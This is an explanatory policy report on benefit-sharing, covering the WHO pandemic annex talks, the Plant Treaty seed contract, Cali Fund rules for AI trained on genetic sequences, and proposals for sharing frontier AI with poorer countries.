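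The framework has the same gap as Nagoya, because a company that designs a vaccine from a published sequence doesn't have to sign a contract. In 2019 the Assembly closed a smaller gap by requiring a contract for some indirect uses, such as when a manufacturer pays another laboratory to work with the virus.

### A fifth of production in a pandemic

COVID-19 fell outside the flu framework, and poorer countries again waited for vaccines that richer ones had bought up. After three years of negotiation, the Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Governments left the most disputed part, the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system, for an annex. *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted* (Greenup and Morich, 2025) explains that countries can't sign the agreement until the annex is ready, and that 60 of them then have to join before it takes effect.

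Article 12 of the agreement already sets out the main benefit. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer should give WHO rapid access to 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it produces them. The manufacturer would donate at least 10% of its production, and WHO could buy the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. The company with 200 million doses would again provide 20 million free and up to 20 million more for sale, but it could no longer choose from a list of options. The same shares would also apply to treatments and tests, and to diseases other than flu.

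The annex was delayed because governments disagreed about who has to become a "participating" manufacturer, when, and in return for what, not because of these percentages. The Assembly expected a finished text in May 2026. Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Organization Members ask for more time to solve difficult negotiations* (2026) reports that the 17-page draft of 29 April still contained 450 pairs of square brackets, which mark wording that countries have not agreed on. The Assembly then extended the talks to May 2027, with the option of a special session in 2026.

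The Africa Group and the Group for Equity speak for most developing countries and together have more than 80 members. The Group for Equity's 33 members include Brazil, China, India and Indonesia. The European Union leads the other side, often with Japan and Switzerland. The United States left WHO in January 2026.

| Question | Africa Group and Group for Equity | European Union and other industrialised states |
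|---|---|---|
| When should users sign a contract? | Before they get samples or data, on standard terms that are part of the annex | It should depend on the user and the purpose, with room for WHO to negotiate each agreement |
| Should databases register users? | Yes, and users should accept benefit-sharing terms | The country that supplies the data should choose between open and restricted release |
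| Should companies share products before a pandemic emergency? | Yes, during earlier outbreaks as well | Some want the pathogens at that stage but resist promising products |

### Contracts for whom?

In December 2025 more than 80 countries submitted draft standard contracts. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) summarises objections from the European Union and others that contracts applying in full to every user from the first stage of research could slow that research and place a heavy burden on small companies. Companies and scientists might also respond by getting their material outside the system.

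The two sides spent nearly a whole day in May arguing over whether the extension decision should mention contracts. Japan, Switzerland and the European Union tried to keep them out, according to *IGWG recommends extension of PABS negotiations to WHA79* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), published by Third World Network, which supports the developing countries' position. Under the decision, negotiators are now to develop "legally binding contracts to be negotiated and signed with WHO". This wording makes a purely voluntary system harder to defend, but "negotiated" still allows the separate deals that the Europeans prefer.

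The EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, has called the demand for contracts a "transactional approach". Indonesia replied that there is nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). Nigeria went further in May and objected to menus like the one in the flu contract. It wanted every manufacturer to accept technology transfer and licences as obligations.

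The European objection is strongest for a university laboratory that wants to compare two viruses, but the flu framework already covers that case. Universities sign the same model contract as drug companies but owe almost nothing under it. A standard contract can therefore treat users differently, as long as its drafters specify the differences in advance.

### Who can see the sequences?

In July 2026 the Africa Group and the European Union each put forward a working model. *Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes the African "federated" model, in which countries or regional centres keep the samples and data. A user registers once with a central catalogue, which forwards each request to the centre that holds the data. The analysis runs there, and only the results leave. A vaccine designer could learn how a new virus differs from older ones without downloading the data. Manufacturers would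 first have to sign a contract with WHO that commits them to donate 10% of the resulting products and sell 10% at cost.

The Africa Group responds to the objection that this would be slow by citing a European genomics network, which the group says answers queries across 22 countries in 5 to 30 minutes. That network handles human genomes, for which privacy rules make such arrangements normal. Its speed shows that the technology works, but scientists in an outbreak often don't know in advance what they are looking for, and exploring data is harder when every query has to go through somebody else's computer.

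The European "hybrid" model builds on the several ways scientists already share sequences. Databases like GenBank are open, GISAID requires users to register, and the newer Pathoplexus lets scientists choose between open release and a period of restricted use. *PABS hybrid landing zone* (2026) proposes keeping all these routes under common rules and letting the provider country choose among them. It stresses that no country would have to share openly.

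Sangeeta Shashikant of Third World Network told Cullinan that the hybrid model breaks the agreement's promise to put access and benefits on an equal footing, because some users could get data anonymously and without conditions. Supporters say the hybrid model would draw in more participants and the contracts would still bind manufacturers. Both models include binding contracts, a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, and a permanent identifier for each sample that would stay with its sequences. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether to allow an open route alongside the controlled one.

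### Before the emergency

The agreement's 20% applies only in a pandemic emergency, the highest level of alarm. WHO can declare a public health emergency of international concern much earlier, as it has done for several Ebola outbreaks that never became pandemics. Scientists want samples at that stage or earlier, when a vaccine could still contain the disease.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that some developed countries wanted access to pathogens of this kind without committing to share products during the smaller emergency. A delegate from a developing country replied that, in that case, governments would not accept a duty to share the pathogens either. This seems reasonable, because a country with an Ebola outbreak needs treatments during the outbreak, and a share of production that begins only if the disease spreads worldwide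 would not help its patients. But a manufacturer may have few doses that early, so a fixed percentage might yield almost nothing, and money or laboratory help could be worth more.

The two sides also disagree about when a country should report a pathogen. Developed countries generally want it to tell WHO within 24 hours of identifying one. Others want to assess the risk first, because a virus found in a remote animal population may pose no immediate danger to people.

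### From July to November 2026

After the two models appeared, negotiators used their September meeting to move towards defining the covered pathogens by combining a list of known ones with criteria for new ones. They also largely agreed that a country that finds a pathogen would first assess the risk, then notify WHO, share material through authorised bodies and attach the identifiers. They did not agree on whether any of this would be a legal duty.

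The ninth round ran from 2 to 13 November with a new co-chair, the French ambassador Anne-Claire Amprou, who had helped lead the last stage of the talks on the main agreement. Cullinan's *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026) reports that the African countries opened the meeting by insisting again that access and benefit-sharing are "inseparable". News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) quotes the other co-chair, Brazil's Tovar da Silva Nunes, as saying that there had been considerable progress on both subjects. But the round ended without a deal, and negotiators scheduled more talks for January, February and March. That effectively rules out a special session in 2026 and leaves May 2027 as the target.

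Medicines Law & Policy notes that the United States has been making its own agreements with some African governments, which could give it pathogen data outside any WHO system. A government that has already promised its samples to the United States has less to offer in WHO negotiations.

Knowledge Ecology International, which campaigns on intellectual property and medicines, thinks both models are wrong to attach the obligation to samples and data. *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026) argues that controlling these gives weak leverage because companies can often get the same pathogen elsewhere. It proposes that governments require manufacturers to prove they have a binding agreement with WHO before registering or selling a pandemic product. Nobody would then need to trace which sample or sequence a company had used.

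This would close the gap for sequences, but only if governments were willing to enforce it. A small country that refused to approve a vaccine until its maker had signed would mainly hurt its own patients. The rule would have to apply in large markets such as the European Union, and well before a pandemic, when a delay would do little harm.

### The seed contract

Crop breeders had already tried standard contracts on a much larger scale. A modern wheat variety can have dozens of ancestors from many countries, so negotiating with each country separately would make breeding almost impossible. Under the 2001 International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, usually called the Plant Treaty, members put 64 food and forage crops, including wheat, rice and maize, into a common pool. The United States, which never joined the CBD, is a member.

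Since 2006, anyone who takes seeds from the pool has had to accept a standard contract, sometimes just by opening the packet. Recipients can't claim intellectual property rights that limit access to the seeds in the form received, and they may pass the seeds on only under the same contract. The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization can start a dispute on behalf of the pool, so a poor country doesn't have to sue a seed company by itself.

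The contract requires breeders to pay when they sell a new variety that contains material from the pool and restrict others from using that variety for research and breeding. The rate is 1.1% of sales after a 30% deduction, or 0.77% of gross sales. Payment is voluntary if others can freely use the variety for breeding.

Suppose a company uses a seed-bank sample to breed a wheat variety that earns €10 million a year. It owes €77,000 a year if it has a patent that stops competitors from breeding with the variety, but nothing if it relies on plant breeders' rights instead. These rights stop competitors from selling the variety but let them use it to breed new ones. Breeders' rights were already the usual form of protection in many countries, so most breeders could avoid the payment without changing their business.

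Companies could also avoid it by using their own large seed collections, or by breeding from competitors' varieties under the same exemption. A new variety also takes about ten years to develop, so any payments were bound to come late. The contract offers an alternative of 0.5% on all the company's sales of the crop, whether or not it restricts others from using the varieties. A company with €200 million in annual wheat seed sales would pay €1 million a year, and it is hard to see why anyone would choose this when the other option could cost nothing.

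Governments therefore provided most of the money in the treaty's fund. Norway, for example, has given an amount equal to 0.1% of the seed sales in its territory each year, and the European Union, Italy and others have made large grants. The first substantial payment by a user took 12 years to arrive. In 2018, the vegetable-seed company Nunhems paid about $119,000, which is more than the Cali Fund has received.

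The contract has worked much better at providing access. International seed banks have sent out millions of samples on the same terms, without negotiating over each one, and many went to public breeders in developing countries. For a country that needs a drought-resistant bean, this access is probably worth more than its share of any royalties would have been.

Members have been trying to fix the payment rule since 2013. Under the main proposal, a company would subscribe by paying a small percentage of its seed sales every year and could take whatever it wanted from the pool. In return, industrialised countries and seed companies want the pool to cover more crops. Many developing countries have been reluctant to add crops without firmer payments. They also want the system to cover sequence data, since breeders can now edit a gene from a database into an existing variety.

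The members considered a package on all three points in Lima in November 2025, but seem not to have agreed on it. Until they adopt a new contract, breeders will keep using the 2006 one, which has a free option and focuses on physical seeds.

### Why flu companies paid and seed companies didn't

The contracts' terms mattered more than their legal force, which can't explain the difference. Both contracts are binding, and the seed contract also has a binding treaty behind it and a UN agency that can pursue breaches, while the flu framework is only a resolution. But the seed contract let most companies choose to pay nothing, whereas a vaccine maker has to choose two options from a list, each of which requires it to give something up.

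Control of the samples is a better explanation. Flu viruses change constantly, so vaccine makers rely on the WHO network for new ones every year, including the seasonal strains that the framework doesn't cover. There are few large flu vaccine makers, and WHO knows who they are. A company that refused to contribute would antagonize a supplier it needs again in a few months. That dependence would also explain why companies pay the $28 million, which their contracts don't mention. A seed company, by contrast, can keep breeding from what it already has.

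Urgency helped to start the flu negotiations, but even with Indonesia's refusal and a pandemic, governments took four years to agree on a framework. COVID-19 was far deadlier, and governments still haven't finished the PABS annex almost seven years after that pandemic began. Fear of the next outbreak gives both sides a reason to talk but also a reason to hold out, since developing countries don't want to wait longest for vaccines again and industrialised ones don't want anything to slow the research.

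The annex will have less control over samples than the flu framework had, because vaccine developers can start from a sequence. An open route like the hybrid model's could become another free option, especially in a cross-border outbreak, when one country's open upload would be enough for everyone. The federated model would remove that option only if no laboratory anywhere, including in the United States, published the sequence first.

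## Do companies that train AI on genetic sequences owe a share?

Under the Cali Fund's rules, large companies that sell AI services related to genetic sequences should pay, but no law requires them to. It is also hard to say which AI companies the rules cover. A developer can train a model on a large part of the public databases, and the model can produce new sequences for people who have never used those databases.

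### How a model learns from DNA

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released an open-weight model called Evo 2 in February 2025. The largest version has 40 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its developers trained it on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from public collections, covering more than 128,000 genomes and DNA from environmental samples. They left out viruses that infect people, animals and plants, to make misuse harder.

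During training, the model receives a stretch of DNA and assigns a probability to each of the four letters that could come next. The penalty is −log₂(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave the correct letter. Guessing at random, with 25% for each letter, gives a penalty of 2 bits, while giving the correct letter 90% reduces it to about 0.15 bits. A program adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the penalty, then repeats this across the whole dataset. Because evolution tends to weed out changes that break important genes, the model gradually learns which patterns occur together in working genes.

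To get a new sequence, a user gives the model an opening stretch. The model adds one letter at a time, according to its probabilities, until it has written a gene or even a small genome. The result may match no entry in any database. It may not work, so somebody has to test it in a laboratory.

In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used Evo models to design complete viruses that attack bacteria. They first trained the models further on thousands of genomes from one family of viruses. Of about 300 designs, 16 worked, and at least one differed enough from known viruses to count as a new species.

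It is hard to name a provider country for these viruses. France is the obvious candidate, because the researchers' template was a virus that scientists found in Paris sewage in 1935, but that sample is much older than the CBD, and the designs also draw on thousands of related viruses from other places. Even so, this is an easy case, because the researchers chose a known template and a single family of viruses.

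Suppose the detergent company uses Evo 2 to design a heat-tolerant enzyme. When it designed one by comparing 2,000 sequences, it could have kept a list of them. With Evo 2, the list would be the entire training set, none of which the company has downloaded. The model has more than 200 letters of training data for every parameter, so its weights can't hold a complete copy for an inspector to search. The weights also don't record which country each pattern came from.

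### Would explainable AI solve the problem?

Lawson, Englezos and Rourke (2025), in *Access and benefit sharing biological materials for machines*, argue that AI threatens the basic idea of ABS, that someone can trace a resource from its source to the product. They distinguish between the data developers use to train a model, the data they use to test it, and the data a user later feeds into it. In the detergent example, the user's data might be a gene from the hot-spring bacterium that the company supplies as a prompt. That gene is fairly easy to connect to the enzyme. Training data affect every output a little, and test data may affect the enzyme only by helping developers decide whether the model is good enough.

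Lawson and colleagues propose a partial remedy in explainability, methods that let people understand why a model produced an output. ABS would need an unusually demanding kind that showed how much each provider's data influenced the output, so that providers were paid more for influential data and less or nothing for unused data. They accept that this may be impossible for many deep neural networks, the type of model that includes Evo 2.

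Without such explanations, they expect every owner of input data to make broad claims on the results, including products that others later develop from them. So many owners could then block each other that useful data would go unused, which economists call a tragedy of the anticommons. Much of the data also has no identifiable owner, but a company could never be sure that no one would make a claim later.

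This is a convincing argument against negotiating a separate contract for each piece of training data. But the paper also suggests that if models were fully explainable, the remaining problem would be how to combine many contracts efficiently. That overestimates what explainability would solve, because people would still disagree about what is fair.

Suppose two countries each supplied a nearly identical gene, and a model needed at least one of them to design an enzyme that earns €100,000 in royalties. If developers removed one gene and retrained the model, it could still design the enzyme. By that test, neither country contributed anything, even though the model would have failed if both genes were removed. Another method, the Shapley value, averages how much value each country's gene adds across every order in which the genes could be added. Whichever gene is added first adds €100,000 and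 the other adds nothing, so each country gets €50,000.

Both calculations describe the model correctly, so governments would have to choose between them. The second seems fairer, but an exact answer for just 20 countries could require training the model on more than a million combinations of their data. Estimates that need less computing exist, but a country that received very little under one would have good reason to challenge it. If the database doesn't record a sequence's country of origin, no explanation of the model can supply it.

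Lawson and colleagues concentrate on individual contracts and leave the common funds to work out their own rules. The Cali Fund's decoupled payments avoid most of the problems they describe. But the fund still has to establish whether a company uses DSI at all, and AI makes even that difficult.

### Which AI companies do the Cali rules cover?

The last entry on the list of sectors in the Convention on Biological Diversity's Decision 16/2 covers information, scientific and technical services related to DSI, "including artificial intelligence". The convention's *Guide for Parties*, which its staff wrote as an introduction and not as an official interpretation, rephrases this as services "using artificial intelligence". Under either wording, the service must relate to sequences, so a company isn't covered just for selling an AI tool for writing legal contracts.

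The decision exempts companies in the listed sectors that use no DSI "directly or indirectly". The table applies this to invented organisations, all above the size thresholds.

| Organisation | How it uses sequences | Should it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| AI company selling access to a protein model | It trained the model on public sequences | Yes |
| Drug maker running an open-weight model like Evo 2 | Another organisation did the training | Probably, as an indirect user |
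| Drug maker whose chemists use a general chatbot | The chatbot's training data included biology papers and some sequences | Unclear |
| Private non-profit that gives a model away | It trained the model but sells nothing | Probably not, though the exemption names only public research bodies, universities and operators of public databases |

A non-profit with no sales can train an open-weight model on public sequences, and a drug maker can then earn money using that model without ever handling the sequences itself. A rule that counted only direct use would therefore let companies avoid payment by using somebody else's model. But if indirect use included every employee who asks a chatbot about biology, the rule would cover almost any large company in a listed sector.

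One clause of the decision could help with open-weight models. Under it, operators of "tools and models" that depend on DSI and make it publicly available should give users the same notice about sharing any income that database operators should give. A developer could easily put that notice on the download page. But it isn't clear whether the clause applies to a model that writes new sequences instead of displaying stored ones. The parties never defined DSI, so they haven't settled whether it includes sequences that no organism ever carried.

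The President's draft from Yerevan, in the Convention on Biological Diversity's records, leaves the meaning of indirect use open and doesn't single out AI in its clauses on contributions. But it recognises "potential asymmetries among users", including those that make only limited or initial use of DSI. An AI company could cite that phrase to argue for a lower payment.

The amounts also depend heavily on whether companies may count only the products that use DSI, a question the COP17 Presidency asked ministers to consider. Suppose a general AI company has revenue of $20 billion, including $200 million from a service for biologists. At 0.1%, it would pay $20 million on its total revenue but $200,000 on the biology service. If it made a loss that year, it could pay nothing, because the Convention on Biological Diversity's guide lets companies choose between the revenue and profit rates. Many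 AI companies spend more than they earn, so this choice may be a bigger gap in the rules than the definition of indirect use.

Charging by product seems fairer to a company that earns 1% of its income from biology, but a company that sells one subscription for everything from designing enzymes to writing emails has no separate biology product to count. It would have to estimate how much of the use involved sequences, probably by examining customers' requests, which drug companies would not want.

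### What companies have done

The Cali Fund's first payment came from TierraViva AI, a British start-up that uses AI to support conservation and has programmers in Nairobi. It gave $1,000 on 19 November 2025, nine months after the fund opened. Eco-Business' *‘Cali Fund’ aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation* quotes TierraViva's chief executive, Paul Oldham, calling the payment an "ice-breaker" for companies that were hesitating.

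Oldham's research had helped inform the fund's list of sectors, including its coverage of AI companies, so he was not a typical executive. The payment shows that an AI company can contribute without first working out what each sequence was worth, but not that a large developer would do the same.

Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, was the first to pledge money but hadn't paid by October 2026. A British government department contacted at least two companies about the fund before it opened, but neither took up the offer. Siva Thambisetty, a law professor at the London School of Economics, said complaints about legal uncertainty would be more credible if industry bodies encouraged large users to start paying.

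Basecamp Research, a London company, instead uses contracts that promise local partners a share of revenue. It collects samples under these contracts in more than two dozen countries and trains its own AI models on the sequences. Because it organises the collecting, it can record where each sample came from and divide money according to what each partner supplied, without having to explain how the model produced a particular protein.

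Basecamp's approach is the best practical answer to the fear that too many owners will block each other, because one company can agree similar terms with all its partners before training starts. Partners may still receive very little. If such a contract set aside 1% of €10 million in revenue, a partner that had supplied 2% of the data would get €2,000. Commercial contracts often keep rates and payments confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a scheme is generous. The approach also depends on keeping the data private. If Basecamp put its sequences in GenBank, other companies could train on them without signing anything.

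Some AI companies will pay for biological data that everybody can use. Biohub, a research organisation funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, announced in *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) that it and its partners were committing $1.8 billion to an open resource for training models of how cells respond to treatment. Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta are investing a combined $300 million, more than 40,000 times what the Cali Fund has collected. The comparison is loose, because the wider commitment includes data and computing as well as cash, and because the project is aimed at human disease, while the CBD doesn't cover human genetic resources. But competitors will be able to use this data too, so free-riding can't be the whole reason that companies stay away from the Cali Fund. The most likely difference is that the $300 million buys new data the companies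 want, while a payment to the fund would be for sequences they already have.

### Does the same claim apply to all training data?

General-purpose models learn from text, images and computer code that people in nearly every country produced. Thomas and others would extend benefit-sharing to this data.

The case for extending benefit-sharing to AI trained on web pages starts from its similarity to AI trained on genetic sequences. In both, a developer takes material that many people made or looked after, usually without asking them, and turns it into a product that a few companies sell. No single web page matters much to the result, but the same is true of most sequences. Bagley argued that this justifies a smaller payment for sequences, not an exemption, and the same reasoning applies to web pages. A levy on revenue would also avoid the need to trace which material contributed to a product.

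The legal basis is much weaker, however. States have sovereignty over their natural resources, but no comparable rule gives Kenya's government a right over a novel by a Kenyan writer. If an AI company owes anything for the novel, it owes the writer or the publisher, probably under copyright law, and paying the government wouldn't settle that debt.

Governments could create a new right by treaty. In 1983, members of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization described plant genetic resources as a heritage of mankind that should be available without restriction, but in 1992 the CBD confirmed that states could control access to them. However, a state's control over a forest is much easier to defend than a claim to own what its citizens write. In some countries, such a claim would give the government income from the work of people it censors.

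The origin of a text can also be harder to define than a plant's. A Nigerian living in London might write about India on an American website. Even if negotiators agreed on a rule, payment by origin would send much of the money to rich countries. English accounts for more than 40% of the pages in Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers have used for training, and Swahili for well under 0.1%, although tens of millions of people speak it. If a $100 million fund paid out by language, over $40 million would go to English pages and less than $100,000 to Swahili pages. The United States, as one of the largest sources of both text and genetic sequences, would be among the main recipients.

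The interim formula proposed for the Cali Fund avoids this outcome because it does not depend on where sequences came from. An AI fund could use a similar formula, with countries' income or access to computing in place of biodiversity. There may be good reasons for such a fund, but it would redistribute AI's gains according to need. Its supporters would have to defend it on that basis, because the countries receiving most of the money would often have supplied very little of the data.

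AI companies can also reply that they already share benefits by offering free services and open-weight models. Canada and the EU made a similar argument about free sequence data. But a free model, like a free database, is of limited use to someone without a reliable connection or a suitable computer.

The case that a developer owes a share is strongest when somebody deliberately built the collection and the developer couldn't easily replace it. If speakers of a small language spend years recording and transcribing it, a company that wants to train a speech model on the recordings knows whom to ask and what it is getting. It can sign a contract with the speakers before copying the recordings, and pay them directly instead of through their government.

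## What would sharing frontier AI consist of, and what access exists now?

Governments that want a share of AI could ask for money, the use of a model, the model itself, computers, training for their people, or something that AI has helped to make, such as a medicine. They might prefer one of the others to money, just as speakers who recorded their language might prefer a working speech model to a royalty. These options differ in what the leading states would have to give up and in how easily those states could take them back.

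### Six things to share

Dennis and colleagues group the options into resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. The table uses narrower categories and adds products made with AI.

| What the giver shares | What the recipient can do with it | What it costs the giver | Can the giver withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Spend it on anything, including things unrelated to AI | The full amount | Only future payments |
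| Hosted access | Use the model as far as the owner allows | Computing for each request, and perhaps lost sales | Yes, at any time |
| Model weights | Run, study and adapt the model | Almost nothing to copy, but perhaps lost sales and all later control | No |
| Computing power | Train or run models of its own choice | A great deal, because advanced chips are scarce | Cloud time, yes; delivered chips, not easily |
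| Skills | Adapt, test and regulate AI systems | Teachers, grants and time | No, though trained people may emigrate |
| Finished products, such as medicines | Treat patients without using AI at all | Production, and perhaps lost sales | Only future deliveries |

Suppose a health ministry in a lagging state wants AI to help nurses in rural clinics decide which patients need a doctor. With hosted access, the ministry could start within days. Nurses would type in symptoms, and a model on the owner's servers would send back advice. The ministry wouldn't need its own chips or AI engineers, but it would depend on the owner's prices and rules, and descriptions of its patients would leave the country.

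The owner also decides how good the access is. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a blog post on how the United States could use benefit-sharing, lists several ways to limit it. The owner could offer a model one to three generations old, or a narrow one limited to medical questions. It could filter the answers, slow the model down, and monitor requests as they arrive or audit them later. A treaty promising "access to frontier AI" would guarantee very little unless it also settled these points.

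If the ministry had the weights, it could run the model on its own computers, train it further in local languages and keep patient records in the country, and nobody abroad could switch it off. But the ministry would have to buy or rent the chips and pay people to maintain the system, so a free model could cost more than a subscription.

Computing power is more flexible, because the recipient can use it to train, adapt or run a model. Dennis and colleagues suggest that states could pool computers, as they pool equipment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, or subsidise cloud time for developers in poorer countries. The researchers are more doubtful about helping countries to manufacture chips, which requires enormous capital and expertise that a country must already have. Packaging chips or running data centres would be more realistic.

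People keep the skills they learn, but they may take them abroad. Dennis and colleagues cite a 2022 count in which only a fifth of AI researchers trained in India had stayed there. Without good jobs at home, a training programme may mostly supply engineers to the leading states.

Most of these resources are of little use alone. Chips are no use without engineers, and everything requires electricity and usually an internet connection. A mobile phone mast may help the nurses more than a better model would. In sub-Saharan Africa, 37% of people were online in 2023, and one study of the region found that only 12% of rural residents had internet access.

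Finished products avoid most of these problems. A clinic without a computer can hand out a drug that AI helped to design, much as it could use vaccine supplied under the World Health Organization's flu contracts. But the country learns little about AI and has to keep asking for deliveries. Money lets the recipient choose what to buy, though somebody still has to decide whether it goes to governments or directly to people.

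### Growth, independence and influence

Dennis and colleagues find three motivations behind calls for sharing: economic growth, technological self-determination and geopolitics.

The growth argument for sharing AI starts from the nearly 700 million people who live in extreme poverty. AI could raise their productivity and improve their public services. It could also automate the labour-intensive work in which many poorer countries now have an advantage, so some countries could lose even if the world became richer. If growth is the main goal, the form of sharing matters less, because cash, medicines and cheap hosted access would all help.

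Technological self-determination is a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology to suit its own needs, without undue outside control. Hosted access adds little to this ability and can weaken it. If the ministry reorganises its clinics around a foreign model and then loses access, it may be worse off than if it had never adopted the model. Weights, computing power and skills are more useful.

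Leading states also have geopolitical reasons to share, since sharing can bring them allies, customers and support for their rules. In 2024, the US government announced a $100 million partnership for AI access and training in developing countries, and China made "shared benefits" a principle of its Global AI Governance Initiative. Wiaterek and Snoeij see such efforts, like foreign aid, as a form of soft-power rivalry, and expect them to concentrate power further in the United States and China.

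Self-determination and geopolitics often conflict. A lagging state that wants independence needs help that the giver can't withdraw, but a leading state that wants influence has reason to keep the power to withdraw it, because the threat keeps the recipient cooperative. For this reason, Dennis and colleagues list coercion among the main risks of benefit-sharing.

Adan and colleagues, in a framework published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, define benefit-sharing as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". It has three parts: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. Including safety in the definition probably makes sharing easier for leading states to accept. It also gives them a respectable reason to refuse, because they would usually judge which capabilities were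 dangerous.

### The main proposals

Under a windfall clause, an AI company promises in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. O'Keefe and colleagues, who proposed it, define "enormous" relative to world output. Suppose world output is $120 trillion and the clause takes 20% of any annual profit above $1.2 trillion, which is 1% of that output. A company with a profit of $1.5 trillion would give away $60 billion, while one with a profit of $200 billion would give nothing, despite being among the most profitable in the world. The clause is therefore insurance against an extreme outcome and is unlikely to pay for clinics in the next few years.

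Companies might agree because a promise to share an unlikely fortune costs them little today, but they can change their minds as the fortune becomes more likely. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and directed anything above the cap to its non-profit parent, which is close to a windfall clause. It removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025, although the non-profit kept a stake of about a quarter. Before the restructuring, Dennis and colleagues found no other company in the AI supply chain whose structure required it to give away profits above a threshold. They suggest that companies may be more likely to keep such a promise if it is legally binding from the start.

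A token tax would raise money sooner. Tokens are the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that a model reads and writes, and developers commonly charge by the token. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested to the news site Axios that governments might take about 3% of the revenue companies earn from each use of their models. A company with $10 billion of such revenue would pay $300 million, even if it made a loss.

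A tax on revenue is easier to run than a tax on the number of tokens. A tax of $1 per million tokens would add 10% to a price of $10 but double a price of $1, so it would weigh more heavily as models became cheaper. It would also miss anyone who ran an open-weight model on their own computers, where nobody counts the tokens. With either tax, a government could keep all the money at home. In 2023 only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations' target of giving 0.7% of national income as aid, so a promise to send the proceeds abroad would deserve some scepticism.

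*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would develop or acquire advanced AI and distribute it to countries that would otherwise miss out. One template is Gavi, which pools donors' money to buy vaccines for poorer countries. If the partnership bought hosted access in bulk, it could start quickly and bargain for a discount, but its members would still depend on the companies selling that access. Training its own frontier model would give members more control, but they might not be able to afford it.

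Civil society networks from developing countries have proposed an intermediate option, a "CERN for AI", according to CADE, a project that supports civil society groups in digital policy. This would be a publicly owned computing facility with a central hub and a network of research centres. It would share computing power with developers in poorer countries, who could decide what to build.

Other proposals would trade access for commitments from the recipients. *Sharing the AI Windfall* proposes that the United States offer allies monitored use of advanced models that are not on general sale, in return for action to stop weaponised AI from spreading through their territory. The post draws on O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", in which a coalition of states adopts safety rules and shares benefits to compensate members for the burden of following them. Dennis and colleagues compare this to Atoms for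 Peace, the 1950s American programme that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

The post also distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power between the two states roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which alters it, for example by giving another state a say in how the leader develops and uses its best models. The post argues that China would be unlikely to stop developing advanced AI in return for ordinary benefits, because the United States could withdraw them once China had fallen behind. Most lagging states have no advanced AI programme to give up, so a smaller offer might satisfy them.

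Any trade of this kind needs credible promises. The two sides could move in small, reversible steps, agree on penalties in advance, or leave something valuable with a third party who gives it to the other side if one of them cheats. These are ordinary diplomatic tools and could work for a modest deal. But according to the post, they might all fail if one state got so far ahead that it could break any promise with few consequences.

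### What users can get at the end of 2026

People in most countries can buy access to leading American models. Dennis and colleagues report that in January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all excluded Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria. OpenAI and Anthropic also excluded Venezuela, and Anthropic excluded Libya and Myanmar. Most lagging states were not excluded by any of the three companies.

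Being off the list does not guarantee access. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within days the US government told it to suspend access for any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States" (The Business Times, 2026, *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos*). Officials had reportedly found ways around the safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic then disabled both models worldwide and called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*). It presumably had no quick way to sort its users by nationality.

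Two weeks later the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) puts the number at more than 100 US companies and institutions, so American organisations were the first to regain access.

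After the interruption, Anthropic publicly released a newer model, Fable 5.2, on 9 November, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. But the interruption shows that users can lose hosted access even when the company wants to keep selling it. If the health ministry had built its service on Fable 5, its nurses would have lost the model overnight because of a decision in Washington that had nothing to do with them.

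American export policy both restricts and promotes the spread of AI. The government limits sales of advanced chips, mainly to hold China back. A rule issued in January 2025 would have extended export controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete packages of American chips, models and applications, so that other countries would rely less on products from America's rivals. Public finance for such exports had been very low. The Export-Import Bank of the United States, which helps foreign customers buy American goods, authorised nearly $8 million for AI purchases between January 2020 and September 2023.

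Chinese companies have released many of their models as open weights. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, and they were some months behind the best closed models. A lagging state that fears losing access may be better off with one of these Chinese models than with a stronger, closed American one, because neither the Chinese nor the American government can take back a copy the state has downloaded.

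Future Chinese releases are less certain. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. Countries could therefore keep the models they have, but those models would gradually fall behind if China later tightened licensing.

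### What the United Nations has produced

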